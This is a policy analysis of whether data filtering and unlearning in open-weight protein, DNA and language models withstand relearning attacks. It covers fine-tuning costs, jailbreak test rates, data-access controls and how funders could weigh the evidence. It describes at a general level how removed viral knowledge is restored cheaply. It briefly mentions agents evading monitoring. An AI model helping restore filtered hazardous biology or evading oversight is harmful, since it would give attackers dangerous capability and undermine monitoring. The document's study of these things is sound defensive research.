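Most of the relearning attacks described so far ran on models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and the researchers already had suitable text. Leading open models are much larger. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights (Russinovich, 2026, *Fool's Gold*). Recovery costs more in larger models, but the measured costs are still tiny. Supporters of data filtering hope that recovery will cost far more at Kimi K3's size, and that attackers will struggle to find text on the most dangerous subjects. Scarce data could be a bigger obstacle than model size, although much of the data that worries people is already public.

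### Protein models of five sizes

A protein language model trains on millions of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. It learns to predict amino acids hidden during training, much as a language model learns to predict words. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and their usual safeguard is to leave viral data out of training.

The UK AI Security Institute published a detailed test of that safeguard in October 2026. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of a widely used design, ESM-2, with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion weights. Every model received the same number of training tokens, so differences between sizes should not come from the amount of training. They compared unfiltered models with models that had gone through one of four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones remove.

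| Filter | What it removes | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Second | Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| Third | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Widest | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |

At 3 billion weights they trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters.

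The researchers tested three abilities. The first was predicting hidden amino acids, with error measured in nats (lower is better). The second was ranking mutations by their effect on a protein, scored by how well the ranking correlated with laboratory measurements (1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated). The third was predicting which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

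The next table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Weights | Extra error on viral proteins (nats) | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The loss grew with every increase in size, although for mutations it was statistically clear only in the two largest models. Error on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size. At 3 billion weights, contact prediction fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on others.

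Filtering had more effect on larger models because it limited their improvement on viral mutations. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071. On non-viral mutations, the two improved almost equally (0.232 and 0.231).

These averages combine very different effects across virus families. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 78% of the extra error at 3 billion weights. The correlation for mutations fell by 0.342 on retroviral proteins but by only 0.018 on proteins from the influenza family. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so filtering could reduce performance most there. A funder worried mainly about influenza would have gained almost nothing from this filter on the mutation test.

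### What recovery cost

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that the third filter removes. They tested most models every 500 steps and counted a model as recovered when it first matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Each cost is therefore a range, from the last test before recovery to the first test that showed it. They measured computing in exaFLOPs, or billions of billions of arithmetic operations, and assumed that an H100 GPU costs $4 an hour. At the efficiency they assumed, it performs about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour.

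The table covers models that had gone through the widest filter. It shows the cost of recovering their ability to predict proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, a group on which recovery was slow. The study reports the computing used at every model size and the dollar cost for the largest model. The other figures are calculated from the study's settings.

| Weights | Computing (exaFLOPs) | Cost | Training tokens |
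|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 | Under 0.13 billion |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–$1.50 | 0.26–0.39 billion |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 | 0.92–1.05 billion |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 | 0.79–1.31 billion |

Recovery costs more in larger models, as optimists argue, since the computing ranges for smaller and larger models don't overlap. But $79 would not stop anyone who has the skill to run the attack.

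Recovery cost even less for the viruses that matter most. For the model with 650 million weights, recovery on pathogens on biosecurity control lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6. The model had already recovered on influenza A and other viruses that infect humans by the first test, for no more than about $2. Recovery on mutations also took less compute than the figures in the table, at 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs for the largest model.

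The attack did little damage to the model's performance on non-viral proteins. In the model with 650 million weights, it raised the error on those proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, while closing a gap of about 0.4 nats on viral ones.

### Why larger models needed more tokens

Maiwald and colleagues first guessed that larger models would recover from fewer tokens, because they learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster with each step. However, filtering had also left them further behind the unfiltered models, and this mattered more. Roughly,

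$$D \approx \frac{G}{g}$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens needed, $G$ is the gap to close and $g$ is the average gain per token. If a larger model gains twice as much per token but has three times as far to go, it needs one and a half times as many tokens.

The evidence that larger models take more tokens to recover is good between 150 million and 650 million weights, where the number of tokens more than doubled. It is weaker between 650 million and 3 billion, where the token ranges overlap. Each token takes 4.1 times as much arithmetic in the 3-billion-weight model, which could account for the whole increase in computing. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

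The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation either. At 650 million weights, removing all viral proteins added 0.361 nats of error on the main group of human-infecting viruses but only 0.029 on unclassified and bacteria-infecting viruses. Yet after the widest filter, recovery on the human-infecting group took at most about a seventh as much computing as on the other viruses, so some proteins are evidently much easier to relearn than others.

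Rathi and Radford had found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computing to relearn medicine. Part of the disagreement may come from the amount of pretraining text. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount, so the share rises whenever the number of relearning tokens does. Developers normally give larger models more text, so the share can fall even as the attacker's computing cost rises. Suppose one model pretrains on 100 billion tokens and relearns a subject in 1 billion, while a model ten times larger pretrains on 1 trillion and relearns it in 3 billion. The share falls from 1% to 0.3%, but the attacker needs thirty times as much computing, because relearning takes three times as many tokens and each token takes ten times as much arithmetic.

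The protein study may also understate the recovery cost, because its models were trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2 models. In the models with 650 million weights, the gap left by the widest filter grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000. Longer pretraining would probably have widened the gap further, but nobody has measured how that would affect the recovery cost.

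### An extrapolation to one trillion weights

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The following extrapolation shows how little their results can say about that. It is an illustration, not a finding of the study. It assumes that cost follows a power of model size,

$$C(N) = C(N_0) \times \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{\beta}$$

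with $N_0$ at 3 billion weights, $C(N_0)$ at $63 (the middle of the measured range) and $N$ at 1 trillion. An exponent $\beta$ of 1 means that the attacker needs the same number of tokens at every size and pays only for the extra arithmetic on each one.

| Exponent | Basis | Projected cost at 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | Slowest rise that the ranges at 650 million and 3 billion weights allow | $4,400 |
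| 1 | Same number of tokens at every size | $21,000 |
| 1.16 | Fastest rise that the ranges at 650 million and 3 billion weights allow | $53,000 |
| 1.9 | Fastest rise that the ranges at 150 million and 650 million weights allow | $3.9 million |

The projections differ by a factor of almost 900, even though they all start from the same cost. An attacker with $10,000 could afford only the first. Even the two exponents from the same pair of models lead to projections that differ by a factor of twelve, only because the researchers tested the models at intervals.

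The true uncertainty is larger, because the extrapolation also assumes that protein models and language models behave alike. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so training them takes less compute than training models of the same size that use all their weights. GLM-4.5-Air, one of the models Russinovich tested, has 106 billion weights but uses about 12 billion at a time. To narrow the range, someone would have to run the same attack on filtered models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights.

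### Removable modules and a fixed attack

Roland and colleagues tested larger language models, but with a different kind of attack. Their method gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module learns from every batch. In the main experiments, the shared part of the model learned from only about half of those batches.

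The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training text in proportion. At every size, a model with its modules for the other subjects removed behaved much like one trained on filtered data. Larger models lost more of the removed subjects, compared with ordinary models of the same size, and regained less when the researchers fine-tuned them on text about those subjects. This is consistent with the protein study's finding on how much filtering removes, and it seems more encouraging about recovery.

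But the attacker had the same 512 passages, about half a million tokens, at every model size, while the pretraining text on each subject grew from about 2.4 million tokens to about 250 million. The attacker therefore had about a fifth as much text on the subject as the smallest model had seen, and about 0.2% as much as the largest had. Roland and colleagues say this is why recovery weakens with size, and that an attacker with much more text or computing power should expect partial recovery even from filtered models. They also measured only prediction error, and trained the two largest sizes once each.

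Maiwald and colleagues continued the attack until the model recovered and recorded the cost, while Roland and colleagues kept the attacker's text constant and recorded how much the model recovered. Larger models help the defender a good deal against an attacker with only a few hundred passages. An attacker with text covering the whole missing subject pays more for computing as models grow, but the cost has stayed under $100 at the sizes tested so far.

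They also suggest that repeated training can't fully replace varied text. Roland's attacker could go through the passages up to 200 times and keep the best result, yet still fell short. In the protein attack, the viral sequences contained at most about 445 million tokens, so the full run must have gone through them at least about three times. The larger protein models needed more training tokens than the small ones, but the attacker got them by reusing the same sequences.

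The modules also have an advantage when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text by subject, deleting modules left a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 after ordinary filtering. A lower ratio means that the model retained less. However, the complete model still contains the subject, and the developer can switch it back on. Someone who stole the virology module for a published model could restore the subject without any training or text.

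### When the text is already public

Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing data out of their estimates. They argue that this is reasonable for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but may not be for other kinds of data.

The same is true of much genome data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning would undo this. According to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, fine-tuning on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses partly recovered the abilities of concern.

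*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model was better than the released one at predicting human viruses it had not seen during fine-tuning, and at predicting which SARS-CoV-2 variants would escape immunity. The paper's authors include the whole team behind the Evo 2 experiment.

The gain on unseen viruses suggests that the model learned something general from a small public dataset, not just the sequences in it. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering, so we can't tell whether the attack fully undid the safeguard. The result is strong evidence that filtering Evo 2 did not make viral knowledge hard to add, but we can't calculate a recovery cost from it.

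GovAI concludes that when the data is public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It adds that fine-tuning a model to recover the filtered knowledge has historically taken time and skill. When data is free and computing is cheap, skill may be the largest remaining obstacle.

### Restricting data that doesn't exist yet

Bloomfield and colleagues propose making data scarcer by controlling access to it. They divide biological data into five levels by how much it could help a model acquire dangerous abilities.

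| Level | Examples of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
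| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, from virus families that could cause human pandemics | Screening before access |

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing environment. They would send their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. The environment would not let anyone export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

The proposal covers only newly created data. It would not have made the protein attack or the Evo 2 attack harder, because both could use sequences that are already public. It would help later, when laboratories produce new measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that publishing models is less worrying if researchers control the data needed for malicious fine-tuning. Biological measurements also take money and expertise to produce, so an attacker without access to them could not easily make their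 own.

This depends on their assumption that measurements of what a virus does, and not just its sequence, are particularly important for dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will function from sequences alone, and that the scheme would need revising if models can generalise widely from sequences. The protein study gives some reason for concern, because fine-tuning on sequences alone restored the average correlation for viral mutations, so the attacker didn't need laboratory measurements for that ability. But ranking mutations is much easier than designing a dangerous virus, and harder tasks might depend more on measurements.

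Other results from the same study support data controls. In models with 650 million weights, filtering out some virus families harmed predictions for those families but had little effect on the rest. The models needed data from a family to predict it well, so withholding data on a newly studied family could be effective.

Attackers may still be able to use substitutes for restricted data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered model with 3 billion weights on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which no viral filter would restrict. This closed 63% of its original gap on one set of viral mutation tests and 33% on a second set, whose proteins were unrelated to the training examples. On the first set, the filtered model's correlation was still 0.091 lower than that of an unfiltered model trained on the same measurements. Restricting the viral data would therefore have left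 the attacker with part of the ability and kept the rest hard to recover.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme needs the cooperation of every country with significant biological research, because open data moves freely across borders. They would also lift restrictions on data about pathogens causing a serious outbreak, so that scientists can share it quickly. That is sensible for public health, but data released in an emergency will stay available afterwards.

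### The accuracy of the data

Even if an attacker finds text on the missing subject, the recovered model will still repeat the text's mistakes. Russinovich provides evidence for this from a different kind of defence. Instead of removing knowledge, he trained a model to answer dangerous questions fluently but get critical details wrong if someone strips out its refusals. He then tested whether an attacker could repair the model by fine-tuning it on a small set of unchecked answers from another source, and ran the same fine-tuning on a model without the defence.

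The table shows the share of critical details that each model stated correctly after its refusals had gone.

| Fine-tuning data | Defended model | Undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 53% |
| Unchecked answers | 38% | 38% |
| Deliberately false answers | 15% | 16% |

The two models started far apart in accuracy but were almost equally accurate after training on the same answers. The unchecked answers improved the defended model but made the undefended one worse. The false answers did not improve the defended model and reduced the undefended one's accuracy to the same level.

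The test used one model with 14 billion weights and at most 100 training answers, and another AI model judged the results. Both models still had knowledge of the subject because Russinovich had deliberately not removed it. A filtered model would have less knowledge of its own, so its accuracy should depend even more on the attacker's text, but this experiment did not test that.

Published relearning attacks avoid this problem because researchers use good data, such as scientific papers. An attacker who collects text from unreliable sources could reduce the model's prediction error on that text just as quickly and end up with a model that is confidently wrong. Recovery cost therefore includes checking the data as well as finding it. This is also a reason to measure recovery with factual tests, because a low error on the attacker's own text does not show whether the text is true.

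### When data sets the price

For the protein models, computing costs an attacker up to $79 and the sequences are free, so the total cost depends on computing and skill. Restricting access to copies of those sequences now would achieve little. For O'Brien's filtered language models, collecting the data determines the cost for an attacker who doesn't already have it.

Whether computing or data would cost the attacker more for a larger model depends on how fast computing costs rise with model size. If the data costs $20,000, the exponents in the extrapolation imply that computing would become the larger cost somewhere between about 60 billion and 8 trillion weights. Below that range, a developer who wants to raise the attacker's costs should care more about access to data than about model size. Within it, nobody yet knows which cost would be larger.

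An attacker can also reuse data, unlike computing. Someone who spends $20,000 on a good collection and uses it on five successive filtered models spends $4,000 per model on data, but has to pay for computing each time. Data costs therefore protect the first model better than later ones, unless each new model needs data that the attacker doesn't already have.

The obstacle is greatest for knowledge that isn't in public databases and that ordinary data can't replace, such as new laboratory measurements. An attacker who wants it has to get past the access controls, repeat the experiments or pay someone who can tell good data from bad. A person expert enough to check the data might be able to help with the attack directly, which would reduce the attacker's need for the model.

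## What evidence should change a funder's decision

Funders have already put money into knowledge removal, and some have published calls for proposals that describe the kind of robustness a method should have. None of the calls covered here specifies how high the recovery cost must be, in dollars, GPU-hours or training steps.

### What funders and laboratories ask for

In early 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months, according to the announcement *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), covers 21 research areas, with a star beside Open Philanthropy's favourites and a dagger beside those where it would set a high bar. Robust unlearning is one of the 21 areas and has neither mark.

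Open Philanthropy required applicants to test whether an attacker who has the model's weights, but not the removed information, can recover that information. It preferred Deeb and Roger's test, in which the attacker trains on some of the removed facts and tries to restore the others "by any means necessary". It wanted a definition that separates unlearning from ordinary safety training.

This criterion doesn't account for an attacker who has text on the subject. O'Brien's filtered models would probably meet it, because relearning some facts can't bring back others that the models never learned. But someone with the right papers can start teaching these models the subject for about $50.

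Whether the omission matters depends on why the funder wants the knowledge removed. Open Philanthropy was concerned that models could help more people build biological weapons, and thought unlearning should protect against theft of the weights. A thief who can steal weights from an AI company can probably also find biology papers, so the criterion is too easy to meet for this purpose. Open Philanthropy was also concerned that AI agents might deliberately evade monitoring, and suggested removing what a model knows about how companies monitor their systems. In that case the adversary is the model itself, which normally can't organise its own retraining, so the criterion fits much better, provided the agent can't look the information up.

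Open Philanthropy has recommended at least two grants for this work, each over two years. Carnegie Mellon University's is $584,108, awarded through the 2025 call (Good Ventures, *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques*, 2025). Michigan State University's is $484,000 (Good Ventures, *Michigan State University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques*). These two grants total about $1.07 million.

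Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists open problems but offers no funding. Anthropic considers unlearning largely unsolved, because people can still extract supposedly unlearned information fairly easily, with or without the weights. It encourages ambitious methods whose models "behave near-identically to models that were never trained on unlearned data", even after someone fine-tunes them to recover the knowledge. This is almost exactly the never-trained standard, but the document doesn't define "near-identically", so a reader can't tell whether a recovery ratio of 0.8 would be close enough.

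The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. It listed unlearning and tamper resistance as separate topics. The fund wanted unlearning methods that resist adversarial prompting and fine-tuning, and models with biosecurity guardrails that "cannot be easily bypassed". That wording is closest to the attacker's-budget standard, but it uses "easily" instead of specifying a budget. The fund also asked applicants to explain how other scientists would validate their findings, and could have used that requirement to insist on an attack by an outside team.

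The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a Challenge Fund that pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to its *Grants* page. Its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists misuse of open-weight models as one of three main challenges for safeguards. The institute is open to research that prevents this misuse or helps society withstand it, so applicants need not work on knowledge removal. Neither page sets a level of robustness.

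In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, safeguards researchers at the UK AI Security Institute gave their best guess that training data curation and audits with full access to the model are two of the most important techniques. They also judged that attackers can undo current fine-tuned safeguards in minutes with dozens of examples. They said future research could change their ranking.

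Casper and colleagues describe the general aim as making harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". All these organisations probably want this, but the phrase lets each applicant decide what is sufficient, usually after seeing the results.

### Two filtering studies and four standards

The best current evidence counts as success under some standards but not others. The table shows how O'Brien's filtered language models and the filtered protein models of Maiwald and colleagues fare under all four.

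| Standard | Filtered language models | Filtered protein models |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained | Pass, almost by definition | Pass, almost by definition |
| Attacker's budget | Fail if the attacker has the text ($50 for partial recovery); may pass if not (perhaps $20,000) | Fail (at most $79, with public data) |
| Learning from scratch | Fail (0.055% of the training tokens, for partial recovery) | Fail (0.25% to 0.42%, for full recovery) |
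| Cheapest alternative | Fail (better models are free) | Fail (comparable models are free) |

The never-trained standard is demanding for a grant on unlearning, but any clean filter would pass it, so it can't help a funder choose between two filtering projects.

The studies get different verdicts only when the test is whether an attacker could afford to recover the knowledge, because viral protein sequences are public while text on hazardous biology may be expensive to collect. The language models may pass this test, but that verdict is provisional because the $20,000 figure is a guess and nobody has finished recovering the removed knowledge.

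Attackers have even easier alternatives than the earlier comparison with Llama suggested. O'Brien and colleagues published the unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones, so an attacker can download it instead of repairing a filtered one. They had good scientific reasons to publish both kinds, and neither is very capable. In the protein study, the original ESM-2 models are a free substitute. Maiwald and colleagues compared them with their own unfiltered models on 217 tests of mutations, and the originals did slightly better at every size. They did not release their weights, so this conclusion applies to a hypothetical release.

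The failures in the table are more certain than the possible pass, which could become a failure if testers missed a cheaper attack. Maiwald and colleagues tested one kind of attack, fine-tuning all the weights. They think cheaper ones are plausible, including editing the weights directly and supplying viral data with each question.

### An invented decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder can spend a grant on knowledge removal or on an alternative such as screening DNA orders, and both cost the same. The removal project is worth 10 units if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, because even a failed project teaches researchers something. The alternative is reliably worth 4. The chance that removal succeeds is 0.2, so its expected worth is

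$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.8$$

and the alternative wins. With a chance of success $p$, removal is worth $1 + 9p$, which passes 4 when $p$ is above one third.

The funder could also change its mind without becoming more optimistic about the research. If the chance stays at 0.2 but success is worth $W$ instead of 10, removal wins when

$$0.2\,W + 0.8 > 4$$

or when $W$ is above 16. If $W$ is 4 or less, removal can't win even if success is certain. A funder therefore has to ask how likely the method is to work and what a working method would be worth, and different experiments answer these.

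Most published evidence is about how likely removal is to succeed. The value of success, $W$, depends mainly on the cost of teaching the knowledge to a model that was never trained on it. If that cost is $50 and anyone can get the data, the funder might cut $W$ from 10 to 2, and no improvement in unlearning would then justify the grant.

### What a pilot is worth

The funder can pay for a pilot before deciding. In the pilot, testers attack an early version of the method and report whether it held. Suppose that a method that works passes 80% of the time, and that a method that doesn't work passes 10% of the time, because the testers missed the attack that would have broken it. The pilot then produces a pass with probability

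$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.24$$

Two thirds of those passes (0.16 out of 0.24) come from methods that work. After a pass, removal is worth $1 + 9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 7$, so the funder chooses it. After a failure, the chance of success falls to about 5% and the funder chooses the alternative. On average the funder ends up with

$$0.24 \times 7 + 0.76 \times 4 = 4.72$$

compared with 4 without the pilot. The pilot is worth 0.72. If a unit represents $500,000, the funder should pay up to $360,000 for it.

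With a false-positive rate of 50%, 56% of pilots pass, and a pass raises the chance of success only to 0.29. The pilot passes working methods as often as before, but it is now worth nothing because 0.29 is below one third and the funder chooses the alternative whatever the pilot finds.

In general, if $s$ is the chance that a working method passes and $f$ is the chance that a useless one does, the pilot's value is

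$$V = 6\,s\,p - 3\,f\,(1 - p)$$

or zero if this is negative. The funder gains 6 by switching from the alternative to a method that works, and loses 3 by switching to one that doesn't.

| False-positive rate | Chance of success after a pass | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.72 |
| 25% | 44% | 0.36 |
| 40% | 33% | 0 |
| 50% | 29% | 0 |

With these numbers, a funder loses 0.24 if the false positive rate rises by ten points, but only 0.12 if the rate of missed successes rises by the same amount. A funder should therefore spend more on making the attack strong than on preventing good methods from failing by bad luck.

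The value also falls as the funder becomes more pessimistic. The earlier rule gives about an 8% chance of success after ten failures, and at 8% the better pilot is worth 0.11. After thirty failures the rule gives about 3%, and at 3% the pilot is worth nothing because most passes would be false positives.

A weak attack can realistically have a false-positive rate of 50%. In the tests by Timm and colleagues, only 1.8% of random jailbreaks were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tester who tried 38 of them would find nothing about half the time, since $0.982^{38}$ is about 0.5, and might report that the safeguards held. A tester who tried four of the experts' jailbreaks, 46% of which worked, would find nothing only about 8% of the time.

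The 8% is optimistic because it relies on the experts' jailbreaks succeeding or failing independently, and many share techniques. The figures are also for jailbreaks, and nobody has measured the false-positive rate of a relearning test. Still, the figures show that four well-chosen attempts can be better evidence than dozens of careless ones.

### Evidence that should reverse the pessimism

The hypothetical funding decision suggests what evidence a funder who now prefers the alternative should look for. Each kind of evidence in the table changes a particular quantity in the calculation.

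| Evidence | Result that would count | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent adaptive attacks | Outside teams who know the method tune their attacks to it and still fail | False positives fall |
| Recovery ratio near 1 | The ratio holds at several levels, with the fastest attack found on each model | Chance of success rises |
| Total cost above a named budget | Computing, data, skill and failed runs together exceed a figure set in advance | Worth of success rises |
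| Cost that rises with size | The same attack costs far more on models with tens of billions of weights | Worth of success rises for leading models |
| No cheaper route | No published model, book or search gives the same help for less | Worth of success holds up |
| General ability kept | Scores on neighbouring subjects barely fall | More developers adopt the method |

Independent attacks come first because they determine how much to believe the other results. The people who built a defence may not look hard for the attack that breaks it, and they may share the same blind spots. The number of outside tests matters less than how different they are. In the example, a pass changes the decision only if it is at least twice as likely for a working method as for a useless one. Passing one weak test raises the odds that a method works by a factor of 1.6, because 80% of working methods pass and 50%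 of useless ones do. Passing two independent weak tests raises the odds by a factor of 2.56, which would be enough. Running the same short attack twice adds almost nothing, because a useless method that passed once will pass again.

Measuring a recovery ratio usually requires a second pretraining run for the baseline, but O'Brien's public models allow a first estimate without one. Developers could apply their unlearning method to the unfiltered model and use the filtered model as the baseline, saving about $78,000 in pretraining. Testers could then attack both models with five learning rates and three random seeds. At $50 to $170 a run, the 30 runs would cost $1,500 to $5,100 in computing. Searching for other attacks, such as rewriting the weights so the model learns faster, would mostly add testers' time.

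Failure in this pilot would be stronger evidence than success. The unfiltered model has little hazardous knowledge to remove, so a method that works on it might not work on a model with much more. A funder could run the pilot first and pay for larger tests only if the method passes.

The funder should name the attacker's budget in advance and ask testers to spend as much as that attacker could. If the attacker has $10,000, a safeguard that withstands a $500 attempt to break it has not yet been tested against the relevant attack.

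Testing larger models could settle more than any other single experiment. The formula used in the earlier projections for a trillion weights also predicts the cost of attacking a protein model with 30 billion weights.

| Exponent | Predicted cost at 30 billion weights | Projected cost at 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | $340 | $4,400 |
| 1 | $630 | $21,000 |
| 1.16 | $910 | $53,000 |
| 1.9 | $5,000 | $3.9 million |

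A result near $5,000 would be strong evidence for the steepest growth, while one under $1,000 would nearly rule it out. Distinguishing among the three lower rates would take more frequent measurements than Maiwald and colleagues made on the 3-billion-weight model, where they had only four test points for the main recovery measure.

The experiment would need a filtered model and an unfiltered one. Pretraining the 3-billion-weight protein model cost about $19,000 in computing, so pretraining two models ten times larger on the same number of tokens would cost about $380,000. That fits within the AI Safety Fund's limit of $600,000 per project if staff costs are modest, but not within a single Challenge Fund grant. Using language models would be more relevant to the biggest open releases but would cost more. With either kind of model, the experiment would measure resistance only to the attacks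 it tested.

To show that attackers have no cheaper route to the removed knowledge, testers would have to give competing open models the same malicious training. They would also have to measure how far a person gets with a search engine, or with the treated model and the relevant papers in its prompt. This evidence goes out of date quickly, because the next open release can overturn it.

Tests showing that a model kept its general ability have to cover subjects closely related to the removed one, where unlearning has often done damage. Filtering left general ability almost intact in both studies in the earlier table, so preserved general ability is the best-supported item in the list for filtering.

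### Evidence that should deepen the pessimism

A funder who wants to be fair to both sides should also decide in advance what would make it give up. The following results should count heavily against a grant:

- An outside team restores most of the knowledge with a short, standard attack, for less than the budget the funder named.
- The never-trained baseline remains cheap to teach at tens of billions of weights.
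- The fast-learning rewrite of O'Brien's filtered models closes the gap with the unfiltered model in long attacks as well as short ones, with both models tuned equally well.
- Novices with AI agents do as well as specialists in a controlled comparison of relearning attacks.
- Somebody publishes a clean dataset on the removed subject, or an open model without the safeguard reaches the same level of help.

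The last of these can happen without any research on removal, so a grant that made sense at the start may stop making sense halfway through. The Challenge Fund pays monthly in arrears against milestones, according to the UK AI Security Institute. A funder could use a similar arrangement to stop a project if it is no longer worth funding.

The protein study already provides some evidence of this kind. Maiwald and colleagues asked whether a model that had regained its score was as useful as one that had never lost the knowledge. They trained the recovered, filtered and unfiltered models on laboratory measurements of mutations in viral and non-viral proteins. On held-out viral proteins, the recovered model's correlation was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's was 0.063 lower, so the attack had restored an ability that an attacker could build on.

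When retroviruses were left out of the attacker's data, recovering capability on the other viruses cost about the same. An attacker with an incomplete collection would therefore lose mainly capability on the missing viruses, and gaps in public data would not hold up the whole attack. Restricting data on the particular family an attacker wants could still help.

A broader filter doesn't solve the problem either. In a model with 650 million weights, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but added only about 1.6 times as much error on viral proteins. The difference in added error grew with model size, so this result is weaker evidence against broad filters for large models.

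Other failures should influence a funder much less. If another variant of RMU fails a short attack, a funder who already gave such variants a 3% chance of working learns almost nothing. A funder also shouldn't lower its estimate because a method designed to stop individuals with a few thousand dollars fails against a government with millions.

### Funding research and relying on removal

A method can deserve a grant long before anyone should rely on it when publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A failed grant loses the funder money and some time, but published weights can't be recalled if the safeguard fails.

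Suppose, in another invented example, that publishing a model is worth 1 if its removed knowledge stays out of reach and costs 50 if it doesn't. Publishing makes sense only when

$$p \times 1 > (1 - p) \times 50$$

or when the chance that removal holds is above about 98%. The good pilot in the earlier example raised the chance to 67%, which justified the grant but falls far short of this. Two independent passes would bring it to about 94%, and three to about 99%. Real testers share tools and ideas, so their passes would count for less.

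Many people can attack a published model, and only one has to succeed. If each of 200 attackers has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. Failed attacks by five outside teams can't rule this out, because even if each team had a 45% chance of success, all five would fail about one time in twenty.

When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can withdraw the model or add another safeguard if removal fails, so the loss might be 1 instead of 50. Removal then needs only a better-than-even chance of holding, and the pilot would be enough evidence. If the weights were stolen, the company could no longer withdraw the model, and the loss could again be 50.

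Filtering costs little and does little harm to a model's general ability, so it may still be worth adopting even if it protects only against attackers with no data. But developers deciding whether to publish a model should assume that a capable attacker will restore the knowledge, and should base the decision on what the model can do after that. This is why the UK AI Security Institute lists full-access audits alongside data curation, and includes withholding high-risk models from open release among the options. Maiwald and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

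A grant can change which models developers release. If one successful pilot of a funded method leads a company to publish a dangerous model it would otherwise have kept private, the grant may have increased the risk. A funder can reduce that risk by stating in the grant agreement which attacker the tests represent, and by asking the researchers to publish the cost of the cheapest successful attack along with the method.
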